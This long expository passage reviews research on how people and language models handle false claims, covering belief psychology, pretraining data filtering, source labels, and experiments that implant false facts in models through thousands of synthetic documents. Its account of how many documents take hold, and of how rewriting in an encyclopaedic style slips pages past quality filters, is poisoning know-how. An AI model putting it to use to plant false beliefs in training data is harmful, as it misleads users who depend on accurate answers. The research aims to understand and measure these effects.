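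Eighteen people first rated how informative various statements about a stranger would be if true and if false. "This person owns a television" is uninformative if true but informative if false, while "this person drinks tea for breakfast" is uninformative either way. Twenty students then saw faces paired with such statements, each marked true or false, and sometimes had to classify a tone immediately afterwards. The tone task again made people remember false statements as true when the statements were uninformative if false. It had no such effect on statements that were informative if false, and people remembered which of these were false as well as they remembered which were true.

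A second experiment measured belief less directly. Sixteen students read statements such as "this person thinks that things turn out for the best", then decided as quickly as possible whether a string of letters was a word. People recognise a word faster when something they have just read has brought it to mind. The students recognised related words such as "optimist" in an average of 626 milliseconds after a statement marked true, 698 when they did not yet know whether the statement was true, and 721 after a false one. If people believed everything they understood, the unverified statements should have helped as much as the true ones. However, the experiment included no neutral statements for comparison, so people may still have believed the unverified ones a little. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the strong form of Spinoza's account, in which understanding and believing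 are the same act, than against a general tendency to believe.

Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, object that Gilbert's participants could not compare the statements with their own beliefs, because they had none about Hopi words or a fictitious criminal. In ordinary life people usually know something about the subject, and Richter and colleagues argue that they need this knowledge even to understand what they read. As well as decoding a sentence, a reader builds a picture of the situation it describes, and cannot build a sensible one without noticing when something does not fit.

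Validation is the quick and largely automatic check of a statement against what one already knows. In an experiment by the psychologist Murray Singer, people read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and the fire grew hotter. They then answered the question "Does water extinguish fire?" faster than people who had read a comparison passage. The story had apparently brought the relevant knowledge to mind, although nobody had asked the readers to look for mistakes.

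In their first two experiments, Richter and colleagues found that people could reject false statements efficiently when they had relevant beliefs, even while doing a second task. In the other two, people evaluated statements even though the task had nothing to do with meaning. False statements interfered with "yes" answers, and true statements interfered with "no" answers. This resembles the Stroop task, in which people are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green, because they cannot help reading it.

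On this account, people can notice a conflict with little effort because they use only knowledge that is already in mind or comes to mind easily, but resolving the conflict may take more effort. A pupil who learned last week that Australia's capital is Canberra will notice at once that "Sydney" is wrong. Someone who only half remembers the lesson may notice nothing, or may notice a conflict and not know which city to believe.

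A pupil who reads a claim that conflicts with what she already believes has a reason to doubt it, but in pretraining such a conflict only makes a model's weights change more.

According to *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, Spinoza's account also predicts that people tag only falsehoods in memory, whereas Descartes' account allows a "true" tag, a "false" tag or no tag. In 2013, Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested this with trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong and one right half the time. Some participants knew beforehand which source was which. This helped them remember the sources of true and false statements equally well, but did not help with the unreliable source. If people tagged only falsehoods, memory for the true statements should not have benefited in the same way.

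The critics' experiments also have a weakness, because people usually read the statements one at a time. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) returned to whole crime reports in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. In their first experiment, 74 students listened to two reports, each read by a man and a woman in turn. The students knew that one speaker told the truth and the other read false statements taken from unrelated cases. Half also had to count every form of the French verb *avoir*.

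Students still judged the criminals more harshly when the false statements made the crime sound worse, by 0.48 standard deviations among those counting verbs and 0.57 among those who were not. The two groups did not differ reliably. The effect also appeared when true and false statements were equally common, and it was weaker when people read the statements as a list. *Processing of veracity cues* likewise reports that people mistook information labelled false for true more often than they mistook information labelled true for false, however clear the labels were.

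These results support Gilbert's conclusion but undermine his explanation. If undistracted people are also swayed by statements they know to be false, a lack of mental effort cannot be the main reason. People may be swayed because they use the false statements to make sense of the story and cannot easily remove them afterwards.

Whether people reject a falsehood thus depends mostly on what they know and how they encounter it. They usually reject it if relevant knowledge comes to mind easily, or if learning that it is false gives them something else to remember. They are more likely to treat it as true if the subject is unfamiliar or the claim is part of a coherent story. Interrupting people does the most harm when the subject is unfamiliar. In later experiments by the group that used the two speakers, the false statements also influenced professional judges. Motivation may matter too. In those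 experiments, paying participants for accuracy helped, but making them accountable for their decisions did not.

### Checking the source as well as the content

In real life, people can often check who is speaking as well as what they say. The anthropologist Dan Sperber and six colleagues argued in 2010 that people need some protection against error and deceit to depend safely on one another for information. They called the abilities that provide this protection epistemic vigilance. In *Beware of vested interests*, Gierth and Bromme (2020) quote the group's description of vigilance as the opposite of "blind trust", not of trust itself.

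Vigilance involves checking both the source of a claim and its content. To check the source, people consider whether the speaker is likely to know and whether the speaker has a reason to mislead. Checking the content includes validation but can also involve slow, deliberate reasoning. A person can use either check when the other is unavailable. For example, the pupil can reject "Sydney" because she knows the answer, or because the classmate who said it is usually wrong.

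Children begin to check sources early. In an experiment that Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris published in 2004, three- and four-year-olds watched one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Both adults then named objects the children had never seen, so the children could not check the names themselves. Those who could consistently say which adult had been right preferred that adult's new names, while those who could not showed no preference. Selective trust therefore depends on remembering something about the person.

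Adults can trust the same source to different degrees depending on the subject and on which side the source takes. As Gierth and Bromme point out, a listener may distrust an oil lobbyist who denies global warming, but have no particular reason to doubt what the same lobbyist says about quantum physics. If the lobbyist says that global warming is happening, against their employer's interests, the listener may find the claim especially credible.

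Suspicion can also make people check the content more carefully. In one experiment that Gierth and Bromme describe, people judged whether conclusions followed from a survey. They were better at spotting an invalid conclusion when it came from a corrupt politician than from a respected member of the community. For valid conclusions, the speaker made no significant difference. A later study found a similar effect only among people less inclined to effortful reasoning, presumably because the others checked every conclusion carefully.

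Gierth and Bromme's experiment used a table of results that most people misread. Suppose 98 patients recover on drug A and 49 do not, while 63 recover on drug B and 21 do not. More patients recover on drug A, but the recovery rate is higher on drug B, at three-quarters compared with two-thirds. Participants saw a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, and a claim that it contradicted. The claim came from a milk producer's lobbyist, a health insurance spokesman or a university scientist.

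People read the table more accurately when the lobbyist argued for his company's product than when he argued against it. Which side the scientist argued made no difference, as expected. It also made no difference for the insurance spokesman, although he had an interest in making an unhealthy drink look worse. Vigilance apparently depends on whether people notice a motive, which is easier with some motives than with others.

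People are much worse at telling whether someone is lying when they have little other information. According to *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies found that untrained people judged correctly 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. This tendency does little harm where most people tell the truth, but it helps liars.

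Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, argues that people are less gullible than psychologists and the public often assume. He points out that people usually give their own opinion more weight than someone else's advice, and that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns rarely persuade people who disagree with them. False rumours spread mostly among people whose views they already fit, and many people who say they believe a rumour do little about it.

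Much of this is compatible with Gilbert's results, because validation would make people slow to change their minds about familiar subjects, and they have no knowledge against which to check claims about invented words. The argument from inaction is less convincing, because people can sincerely believe a rumour and still not act on it, just as they don't act on many true beliefs. Existing views also protect people from false claims only as far as those views are accurate. A pupil who is sure that Australia's capital is Sydney will find "Canberra" implausible.

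### What gets past the check

In 1981 Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew that Noah built the ark. This error, known as the Moses illusion, shows that people can miss a mistake even when they know the correct fact. People often seem to check only whether a statement roughly fits what they know. Moses and Noah are both men from the Old Testament, so the wrong name is easy to miss, whereas a name from a quite different setting would be noticed. The question also draws attention to the number of animals and away from the name.

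Repetition can weaken the check further. People are more likely to judge a statement true if they have heard or read it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* traces the research to an experiment by Hasher and colleagues, who asked people to rate how true trivia statements were over several sessions. People rated repeated statements as truer than new ones, whether or not the statements were true. Later researchers have found the same effect with rumours, product claims, fake news and health information, and in young children as well as adults. A 2010 meta-analysis by Alice Dechêne and colleagues estimated its size at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign that it is true.

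In 2015, Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported that repetition raised belief even in statements that contradicted what people knew, such as that a sari is the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list several later studies with the same result, and add that people tend to underestimate how much repetition affects them. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* gives figures from an online study, shown below for a condition in which 30 per cent of the statements were true.

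| Statement | Judged true when new | Judged true when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| True, and within people's knowledge | 70.9% | 75.2% |
| False, and within people's knowledge | 15.2% | 25.4% |
| True, and outside their knowledge | 42.2% | 52.6% |
| False, and outside their knowledge | 32.0% | 41.8% |

Repetition raised belief in false statements by about ten percentage points, whether or not people had the knowledge to reject them. But people still rejected about three-quarters of the repeated falsehoods they knew enough to reject. They believed these less often than falsehoods on unfamiliar subjects that they were seeing for the first time, so knowledge influenced belief more than repetition did.

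In a second study, the effect on known falsehoods was less than four points when 30 per cent of the statements were true, and about twelve points when 70 per cent were. People may rely more on familiarity when most of what they read is true.

Repetition can also affect the knowledge people use to check claims. The Debrief's *Truth Effect* reports four experiments in which 773 participants read some trivia statements and later said which ones they had known before the experiment. They were more likely to say this of statements they had just read than of new ones, even when the statements were false. Someone who mistakes a recent claim for long-standing knowledge is likely to accept it when she sees it again, and could use it to judge other claims.

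Asking people to evaluate each claim does not reliably solve the problem. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023), in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity*, had some participants guess whether statements were true before learning the answer, while others just learned the answer. Guessing improved learning in only one of three experiments, took longer, and left people more likely to think that false statements were true. Judging a statement once did improve the next judgement in the glark experiment, but those students had already learned the facts and could usually judge correctly. Someone who guesses that a false statement is true has to undo that guess afterwards.

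### Remembering a claim together with its rejection

Many of these experiments test whether people later call a false statement true. People might do so because they believed the statement, or because they remembered it but forgot that it was false. Storing a claim is different from believing it. A pupil who knows that many people wrongly think Sydney is Australia's capital has stored the claim without believing it. She needs to remember it to recognise the mistake when someone else makes it.

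Rapp, Hinze and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information*, note that readers take in even obvious inaccuracies and sometimes rely on them in later tasks. Validation therefore does not keep false sentences out of memory. Richter and colleagues make the narrower claim that validation helps determine which information becomes part of a person's view of the world.

If people store a claim and its rejection separately, they can forget one and remember the other. A person who forgets where she read something may also forget that she had reason to doubt it, and people may keep using a claim after it is retracted. However, people who learn about a false claim do not always believe it.

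*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* tested Spinoza's account in an experiment with about 400 people. Some read a fact-check that rejected a claim they had not met before, others read the fact-check while doing a second task, and a third group read nothing about the claim. On Spinoza's account, the distracted readers should have believed the claim because they had no chance to reject it. In a later test, they believed it no more than the people who had never met it, and the undistracted readers believed it less. So people can learn a claim and its rejection together, and the claim does not necessarily become a belief even when distraction stops the rejection from reducing belief.

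Some of the text used to train a language model states a claim and rejects it in the same sentence, as in "Many people wrongly think that the capital of Australia is Sydney". A model can learn to produce that whole sentence, but the writer supplied the rejection. A person can read "The capital of Australia is Sydney" on its own and reject it herself.

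## How developers select and label text before training

A language model cannot reject text during pretraining, but its developers discard most of the text they collect before pretraining begins. This filtering is the closest thing in ordinary practice to a person checking sources. A pupil who hears that Australia's capital is Sydney can compare the claim with what she already knows, whereas developers' software sorts whole pages before the model has learned anything. It mostly measures how a page is written and how much similar pages improve test scores. Some developers also label each page with its source. This can speed up learning, but it does not necessarily mean that the model relies more on better sources.

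### From the web to the training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this selection step by step. About three-quarters of the text for the first stage of training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The developers extract the readable text from each page's code, then apply simple rules to 252.6 billion documents. The rules remove pages whose addresses are on a list of spam and adult sites, as well as pages that are too short or too long, have too many symbols or too much internal repetition, or are not in English. About 15 per cent of the documents remain. The address list is the only rule based on who published a page, and it does not include publishers for being unreliable.

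Two-thirds of the surviving documents are exact copies of others, and the developers remove these. They also remove near-copies, keeping the most recent version, and long passages that recur across pages, which leaves 9.7 billion documents. They acknowledge that pages with many copies tend to be better, so removing copies discards a weak sign of quality. Removing copies also affects which claims the model learns, because fifty websites that copied one article would otherwise give the model fifty chances to store the article's mistakes, much as repetition makes a claim more believable to a person. The model still sees a mistake fifty times if fifty writers make it in their own words.

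A quality classifier, a small program trained to tell two sets of examples apart by their words, then scores every remaining page. One set contains ordinary web pages. The other, favoured set contains chatbot conversations, instructions with their answers, and replies from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A high score therefore means a page resembles a helpful answer. The developers also sort the pages into 24 topics and divide each topic into 20 levels of quality.

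To decide how much text on each topic to use, the developers trained many small models, each with 30 million weights, on different mixtures. They measured how many bits each model needed to encode the correct answers to test questions. They then fitted a formula that predicts this number from the mixture, and looked for the mixture with the lowest prediction. The result favours science, mathematics and software. Accuracy has some indirect influence, since text that misstates facts should not help a model answer factual questions, but the proportions do not rank sources by reliability. The developers use one collection of mathematical web pages about four and a half times, but only two-thirds of their text from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, which makes up 0.04 per cent of the total.

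Finally, developers repeat the web pages with the highest quality scores. In one example, they drop the lowest 40 per cent of pages and use the top 5 per cent seven times. Repetition changes what a model learns, because its probabilities come to match the proportions in its training text. Suppose ten pages complete a sentence about Australia's capital with "Canberra" and two complete it with "Sydney". If every page appears once, the probability of "Sydney" tends towards 2/12, or 17 per cent. If the two wrong pages are in the top 5 per cent and the other ten appear once each, it tends towards 14/24, or 58 per cent. But most polished pages about Australia name the right capital, so repeating them probably helps more often than it harms.

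In all these steps, developers accept or reject text without judging each claim in it, whereas a reader can believe one sentence on a page and doubt the next. A person can also remember a claim and the fact that they rejected it, but the model cannot do this for the pages that developers discard, because it is never trained on them.

### A polished falsehood and a clumsy truth

A quality classifier can miss factual errors. In an invented example, one page is a school worksheet. It defines a capital as the city where a country's government meets, wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, and ends with an exercise in which pupils find Sydney on a map. Another page is a forum post that gives the correct answer, "lol no its canberra!! went w school, parliaments there n everything".

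FineWeb-Edu is a large collection of educational web pages selected by a classifier. Its developers had a language model, Llama 3, grade more than 400,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained the classifier, a much smaller model, to imitate the grades. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reproduces the grading instructions. A page earns one point for basic information on an educational topic and another for some educational content, even if it is superficial or badly organised. It earns a third point if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from the school curriculum, and a fourth if it is also clearly written and offers substantial material, such as exercises. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material.

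None of these criteria mentions accuracy. The worksheet could earn three or four points, while the post would probably earn one at most. A rule against very short pages might remove the post before scoring. Llama 3 can probably identify Australia's capital and might give the worksheet a lower score for its error, although the prompt doesn't ask for this. The smaller model has only 110 million weights and is less likely to detect the error. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu keeps pages whose score rounds to 3 or more, so the dataset would probably include the worksheet but not the post.

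Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much style alone can change such decisions. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, a general collection of web text, and had a language model rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. The model had to keep all the facts, add none and keep the length roughly the same. Three classifiers then scored both versions.

| Classifier | Mean score, original page | Mean score, Wikipedia style | Rise |
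|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 0.30 |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | 0.43 |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 0.41 |

With a pass mark of 3, between 5 and just over 7 per cent of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored 2 or less. The figure for the FineWeb-Edu classifier is about 7 per cent in the paper's abstract but 6 per cent in its main text. In a further test of that classifier, average scores rose in all 26 subject areas.

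One original page was a review of a cup of tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version was no more educational, but its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, enough to pass after rounding. A page about teaching binary code already read like educational material, and its score hardly changed (from 4.17 to 4.15).

Some of the increase may be legitimate, because the grading instructions reward clear and orderly writing, but that can hardly explain the tea review. Part of the problem seems to be the grades that the classifiers learned to imitate. When students graded 100 pages by the same instructions, they gave 0.77 points less on average than a Llama model did. The experimenters had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. Their results show that a change of style can reverse a decision while the facts stay the same. Anyone who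 wanted to get a false claim into a model's training text could exploit this, though the experimenters did not test false pages.

### Putting the address in front of the page

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, point out that developers usually strip out a page's source, author and date before training. The model then has to infer from the words what kind of page it is reading. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes this with a simple formula for a training text that has only two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. If *x* is the next token, *t* the text so far and *s* the source, the model's prediction is

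*p*(*x* | *t*) = Σₛ *p*(*x* | *t*, *s*) *p*(*s* | *t*)

The model in effect predicts how text from each source would continue, and weights each prediction by how likely the text is to come from that source. Suppose a sentence about Australia's capital continues with "Canberra" 95 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 60 per cent of the time on Reddit. If both sources are equally likely, the model should give "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60, or about 0.78. If the wording makes Reddit four times as likely as Wikipedia, the probability falls to 0.67. A label that identifies the source as Wikipedia raises it to 0.95.

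Metadata conditioning is training a model on documents that are preceded by information about them, such as their web addresses. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's domain name before each page. They calculated the loss only over the page's tokens, because training the model to predict the domain names as well made it slightly worse. The domain name still affects training because it is part of the context the model uses to predict the page.

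A model trained throughout on text that began with web addresses averaged 50.3 on ten tests when the addresses were missing, compared with 55.7 after ordinary training. People do not normally begin a question with a web address, so Gao and colleagues left the addresses out for the last tenth of training, and the average rose to 56.7.

Models with 600 million to 8 billion weights all benefited. In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion weights trained on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, although they argue that results would vary little between runs.

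They also put a web address in front of the test questions. On a common-sense test, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no address, 60.9 per cent with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 per cent with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model had evidently learned something about what people write on different sites, and could use it when given a site's address.

### Which labels speed up learning

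*URLs Help, Topics Guide* compared several kinds of label in models with 1.5 billion weights, trained on text from FineWeb-Edu. Nine-tenths of the text had a label, and the rest had none, so the models learned from the start to work with or without labels. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. Neither quality scores nor labels for a page's topic and format sped up training.

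Addresses helped when five solved examples came before each question, but with no examples the average score was 46.9, compared with 46.7 after ordinary training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried Gao and colleagues' method of leaving out the addresses at the end of training, and found no gain. They suggest that differences in the data, the models or the testing software might explain this.

*Beyond URLs*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, revised the finding about quality scores and topics. The earlier quality label had only three values, because FineWeb-Edu leaves out pages that score below 3. When the label gave the score in two digits, training on 60 billion tokens again matched training on 100 billion. With more specific descriptions of topic and format, training on 80 billion tokens did better than training on 100 billion.

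| Label in front of each page | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score with three values | 46.6 |
| Quality score in two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in a model's own words | 47.3 |
| The same five meaningless tokens on every page | 47.1 |

The differences are small, but they suggest that how detailed a label is matters more than its subject. The results are only loosely relevant to proposals to sort sources into a few levels of trust, because the scores measured educational value and the worst pages had already been removed from the collection.

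Addresses also made the training loss fall faster than any other label did. *Beyond URLs* attributes this to copying. The end of an address often summarises the page, so a model can predict some of the text by repeating words from the address. A faster fall in loss may therefore mean only that the text has become easier to predict.

### When a short question gives too little away

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested when labels help, using artificial grammars instead of real text. Each sentence began as a single symbol, which rules expanded over five levels into a string of tokens. Each level used one of two sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The experimenters compared training without labels to training with labels that identified the rule set used at one, three or all five levels.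 In training with labels, half the sentences had labels and the rest had blanks.

They then gave a small 12-layer model the beginning of a sentence, without a label, and checked whether the sentence it produced followed the rules.

| Levels named in the label during training | Correct after 5 tokens | Correct after 10 tokens | Correct after 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 83% |
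| One | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 82% |

Training on detailed labels severely hurt the models' performance when they saw only five tokens. The experimenters also tried to identify the rules that had produced a sentence from each model's internal state. After five tokens, they did little better than chance with the models trained on detailed labels, but much better with the model trained without labels. The difference largely disappeared with prompts of 50 or 100 tokens.

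A label gives the model the source, *s* in the formula above, so the model gets less practice at inferring it from the text. The average loss on unlabelled sentences was about the same however the experimenters had trained the model, so it did not reveal the problem.

Models trained on real text have not failed as badly. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that short prompts removed the benefit of training with web addresses but did not make the model worse than one trained without them. Real sentences also contain more clues than five symbols from an artificial grammar. But many factual questions are short, and one like "What is the capital of Australia?" gives a model few clues about whether to continue like an encyclopaedia or a forum.

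### Why faster learning is not trust

Gao and colleagues suggest that the speed-up may occur because the model learns to prioritise useful sources, or because it organises information better without learning which sources are good. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text, in which a marker helped a model store useful facts, fits the idea that models can prioritise some text. But the marker distinguished useful text from junk and didn't indicate whether claims were true.

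Other results favour the explanation based on organisation. When Gao and colleagues replaced each website's name with a random string, the model did just as well. The strings showed which pages came from the same site, but not which site. The model could still have learned from the pages what each site was like, so this experiment does not rule out a preference for good sources. The five meaningless tokens in *Beyond URLs* produced part of the gain. That is harder to explain as trust, because the tokens were the same on every page and so contained no information about its source.

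A label can also improve a model's predictions without making it favour one source over another. If labels identify one page as coming from Wikipedia and another as coming from Reddit, the model can become better at predicting both, including the mistakes Reddit users typically make. Developers sometimes want a model to keep sources separate in this way. *MAPLE* (2026) put the address, country and continent in front of news articles to train models for questions whose answers depend on where the person asking lives. A model that favoured one country's articles would do worse at that task.

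Better sorting and greater trust could each raise test scores, so the scores alone cannot distinguish between them. A more direct test would be to train a model on conflicting claims from sources with different labels, then ask it about the claims without naming a source. If the model usually repeated the claim from the more reliable source, even when both claims had appeared equally often, that would be evidence of trust.

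## Whether training itself weighs who is speaking

During training, a language model can come to learn more from sources that have been right before. So far, researchers have shown this clearly only with artificial labels, and the effect is small. When they trained models on thousands of more realistic documents, citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no clear difference. How plausible the claim already was to the model and whether the documents agreed with one another mattered more.

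Putting a page's web address before its text can speed up training without making a model rely more on good sources. The experiments described here test that reliance more directly. In most of them, the researchers asked the model about a claim without naming its source, so any difference in the answers had to come from what the model had stored.

### A source with a track record

In implicit meta-learning, ordinary training leads a model to learn more from text that is marked like text that was useful earlier. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues introduced the idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2024, first released in 2023). They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights on facts about 4,000 famous people, using six questions about each person that covered gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality.

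The experimenters replaced each person's name with an alias, a random string of letters. They also wrote definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag for the definition's source and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra. A model that learns this definition can answer "Queen" when asked what xyz did.

In the first stage of training, each definition carried one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers to the questions, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom. Each tag was used for 1,000 people. Definitions and questions were separate pieces of text, so the model could connect them only through its weights.

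In the second stage, the experimenters trained the same model only on definitions, for new aliases and new people. All of them were correct, regardless of tag. This stage had no questions, so treating the tags differently gave the model no advantage in training.

The model nevertheless answered later questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but statistically significant over 20 runs with different random strings. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. During training, the model had learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had learned the sentences from the unreliable source but used them less when answering questions.

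This happened only when the tags helped predict which definitions were true. When each tag was right half the time in the first stage, the model did not distinguish between them. When the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 5 per cent, the model relied on the tag more than on the facts. It took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the false ones.

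The effect was stronger in larger models and became noticeable at about one billion weights. This may be partly because the test requires background knowledge, such as that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom. The effect also appeared in several other language models, in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, and in an image classifier. On the direct questions, however, it disappeared when the person's name came before the alias, probably because models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

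### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation is gradient alignment. Let *g* be the gradient of the loss on a definition, and *h* the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. A small training step on the definition changes the weights by −η*g*, where η is the size of the step. The loss on the question then changes by about

Δ*L* ≈ −η (*g* · *h*)

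If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product *g* · *h* is positive, and learning the definition also makes the model better at answering the question. If they are at right angles, the product is zero, and the model can learn the definition word for word without getting better at answering the question. This would explain how the model could predict both kinds of definition equally well but use one kind more.

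To test this, the experimenters compared the gradients of definitions and questions that the model had not yet trained on. The gradients were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. The reason training produces this alignment is less clear. Models usually train on small batches of examples, which is thought to favour weights for which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. The effect weakened as batches grew, and it almost vanished when each batch contained nearly all the data. But large batches also made the model worse at everything, so this evidence is inconclusive.

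The tag seems to affect how the model learns a definition. The model probably does not look up the tag later to select which definitions to use in an answer. The experimenters used a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to try to identify the tag from the model's internal state while it was answering a question. The probe failed with their standard definitions, although it succeeded when the alias came before the tag.

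*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers from its earlier training data that a source is reliable. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider a similar idea, that the tags come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". They think this idea is helpful for understanding the result, but wouldn't have allowed anyone to predict it.

The experimenters also report a result they cannot explain. Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag, which the model had not seen before. On direct questions about names, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the reliable tag. This is surprising if the model had learned to trust the reliable tag. The first stage may have made the model discount both familiar tags, and the unreliable one more. When the experimenters combined the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag than with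 the new one. Overall, the results show that the model learned to tell a better source from a worse one, but not that it gave a source with a good record more weight than a source with no record.

*Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) provides more recent evidence that models learn how reliable a label is. The experimenters fine-tuned models on questions with an annotation marking one of the possible answers. The more often the annotation had marked the right answer in training, the more often the models followed it later. One model trained with the word "Reward" in the annotation followed it less when the made-up word "Florp" replaced "Reward", and least when "Cost" did. The annotation was present when the models answered, so these tests show how models use a label while reading, not whether the label affects what they store.

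### Thousands of documents about one false fact

Random tags and aliases look nothing like the text developers train models on. Synthetic document fine-tuning is closer to ordinary training. It uses many generated documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* to give models 24 false facts, usually one at a time. Their main model was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights.

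The experimenters first wrote a detailed description of a world in which the false fact was true. A language model then wrote and revised 40,000 documents, each about 500 tokens long, consistent with that description. The experimenters put the same marker in front of every document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

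They chose facts from four classes of plausibility.

| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Events before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Particular reports, but not general knowledge |
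| Subtle falsehoods | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, if someone looks closely |
| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would merely repeat such a claim or treat it like something it had learned in pretraining. They call this belief depth, and they measure whether the model uses the claim in tasks that do not mention it (generality), whether it maintains the claim under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and how closely its internal representation of the claim resembles its representation of true statements.

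To test whether a model would apply a false fact across different tasks, researchers gave one model the false fact that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, not 350°F. They then asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Across the 24 facts, models trained on synthetic documents often used the false fact in such tasks, though least often when it was egregiously false. An editing method that directly changes selected weights was much less effective.

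To test whether models would keep affirming the implanted facts, the researchers told them that someone had just trained them on something false and asked them to answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. The trained models kept affirming most of the implanted facts and often argued that the other model was wrong. Longer reasoning made little difference. One model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but it still gave 450°F as the best temperature.

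Models given the false facts only in their prompt used them in many tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to treat facts in a prompt as true. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but these models still gave up the facts more readily under repeated objections than models that had learned false facts from synthetic documents.

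For the internal measure, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones. The probes usually classified the implanted false fact as true and the correct fact as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and the probes detected most of the false ones. They missed all the false facts about events after the training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a false fact does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because synthetic documents also differ from ordinary text in word choice.

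### How much it takes, and which facts resist

The experimenters varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to treat a false fact as true at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. For the more plausible facts, 10,000 documents were enough for high scores on direct questions. Scores for egregious facts kept rising with more documents.

Even then, egregiously false facts did not hold up in every test. The model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. That probability predicted the success of training fairly well, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most of their measures. The model's own rating of the fact's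 plausibility, from one to ten, was a weaker predictor.

This is consistent with the calculation for a single token, in which a surprising word changes the weights more than an expected one, because a larger change at each step does not guarantee that a fact will take hold. A model that starts by giving a claim a very low probability must change more to reach a high one, and it has also learned many other things that depend on the usual law of gravity. The documents probably leave much of this knowledge in place, where a question or an objection can bring it back.

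### Famous institutions, invented ones and none

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether models learned more from documents that looked credible. They had a language model revise the finished documents in four ways. The first version replaced the invented people and institutions with real, well-known ones, and the second used invented but believable ones. The third removed all affiliations and other signs of credibility. The fourth kept the people and institutions but replaced technical language with everyday words.

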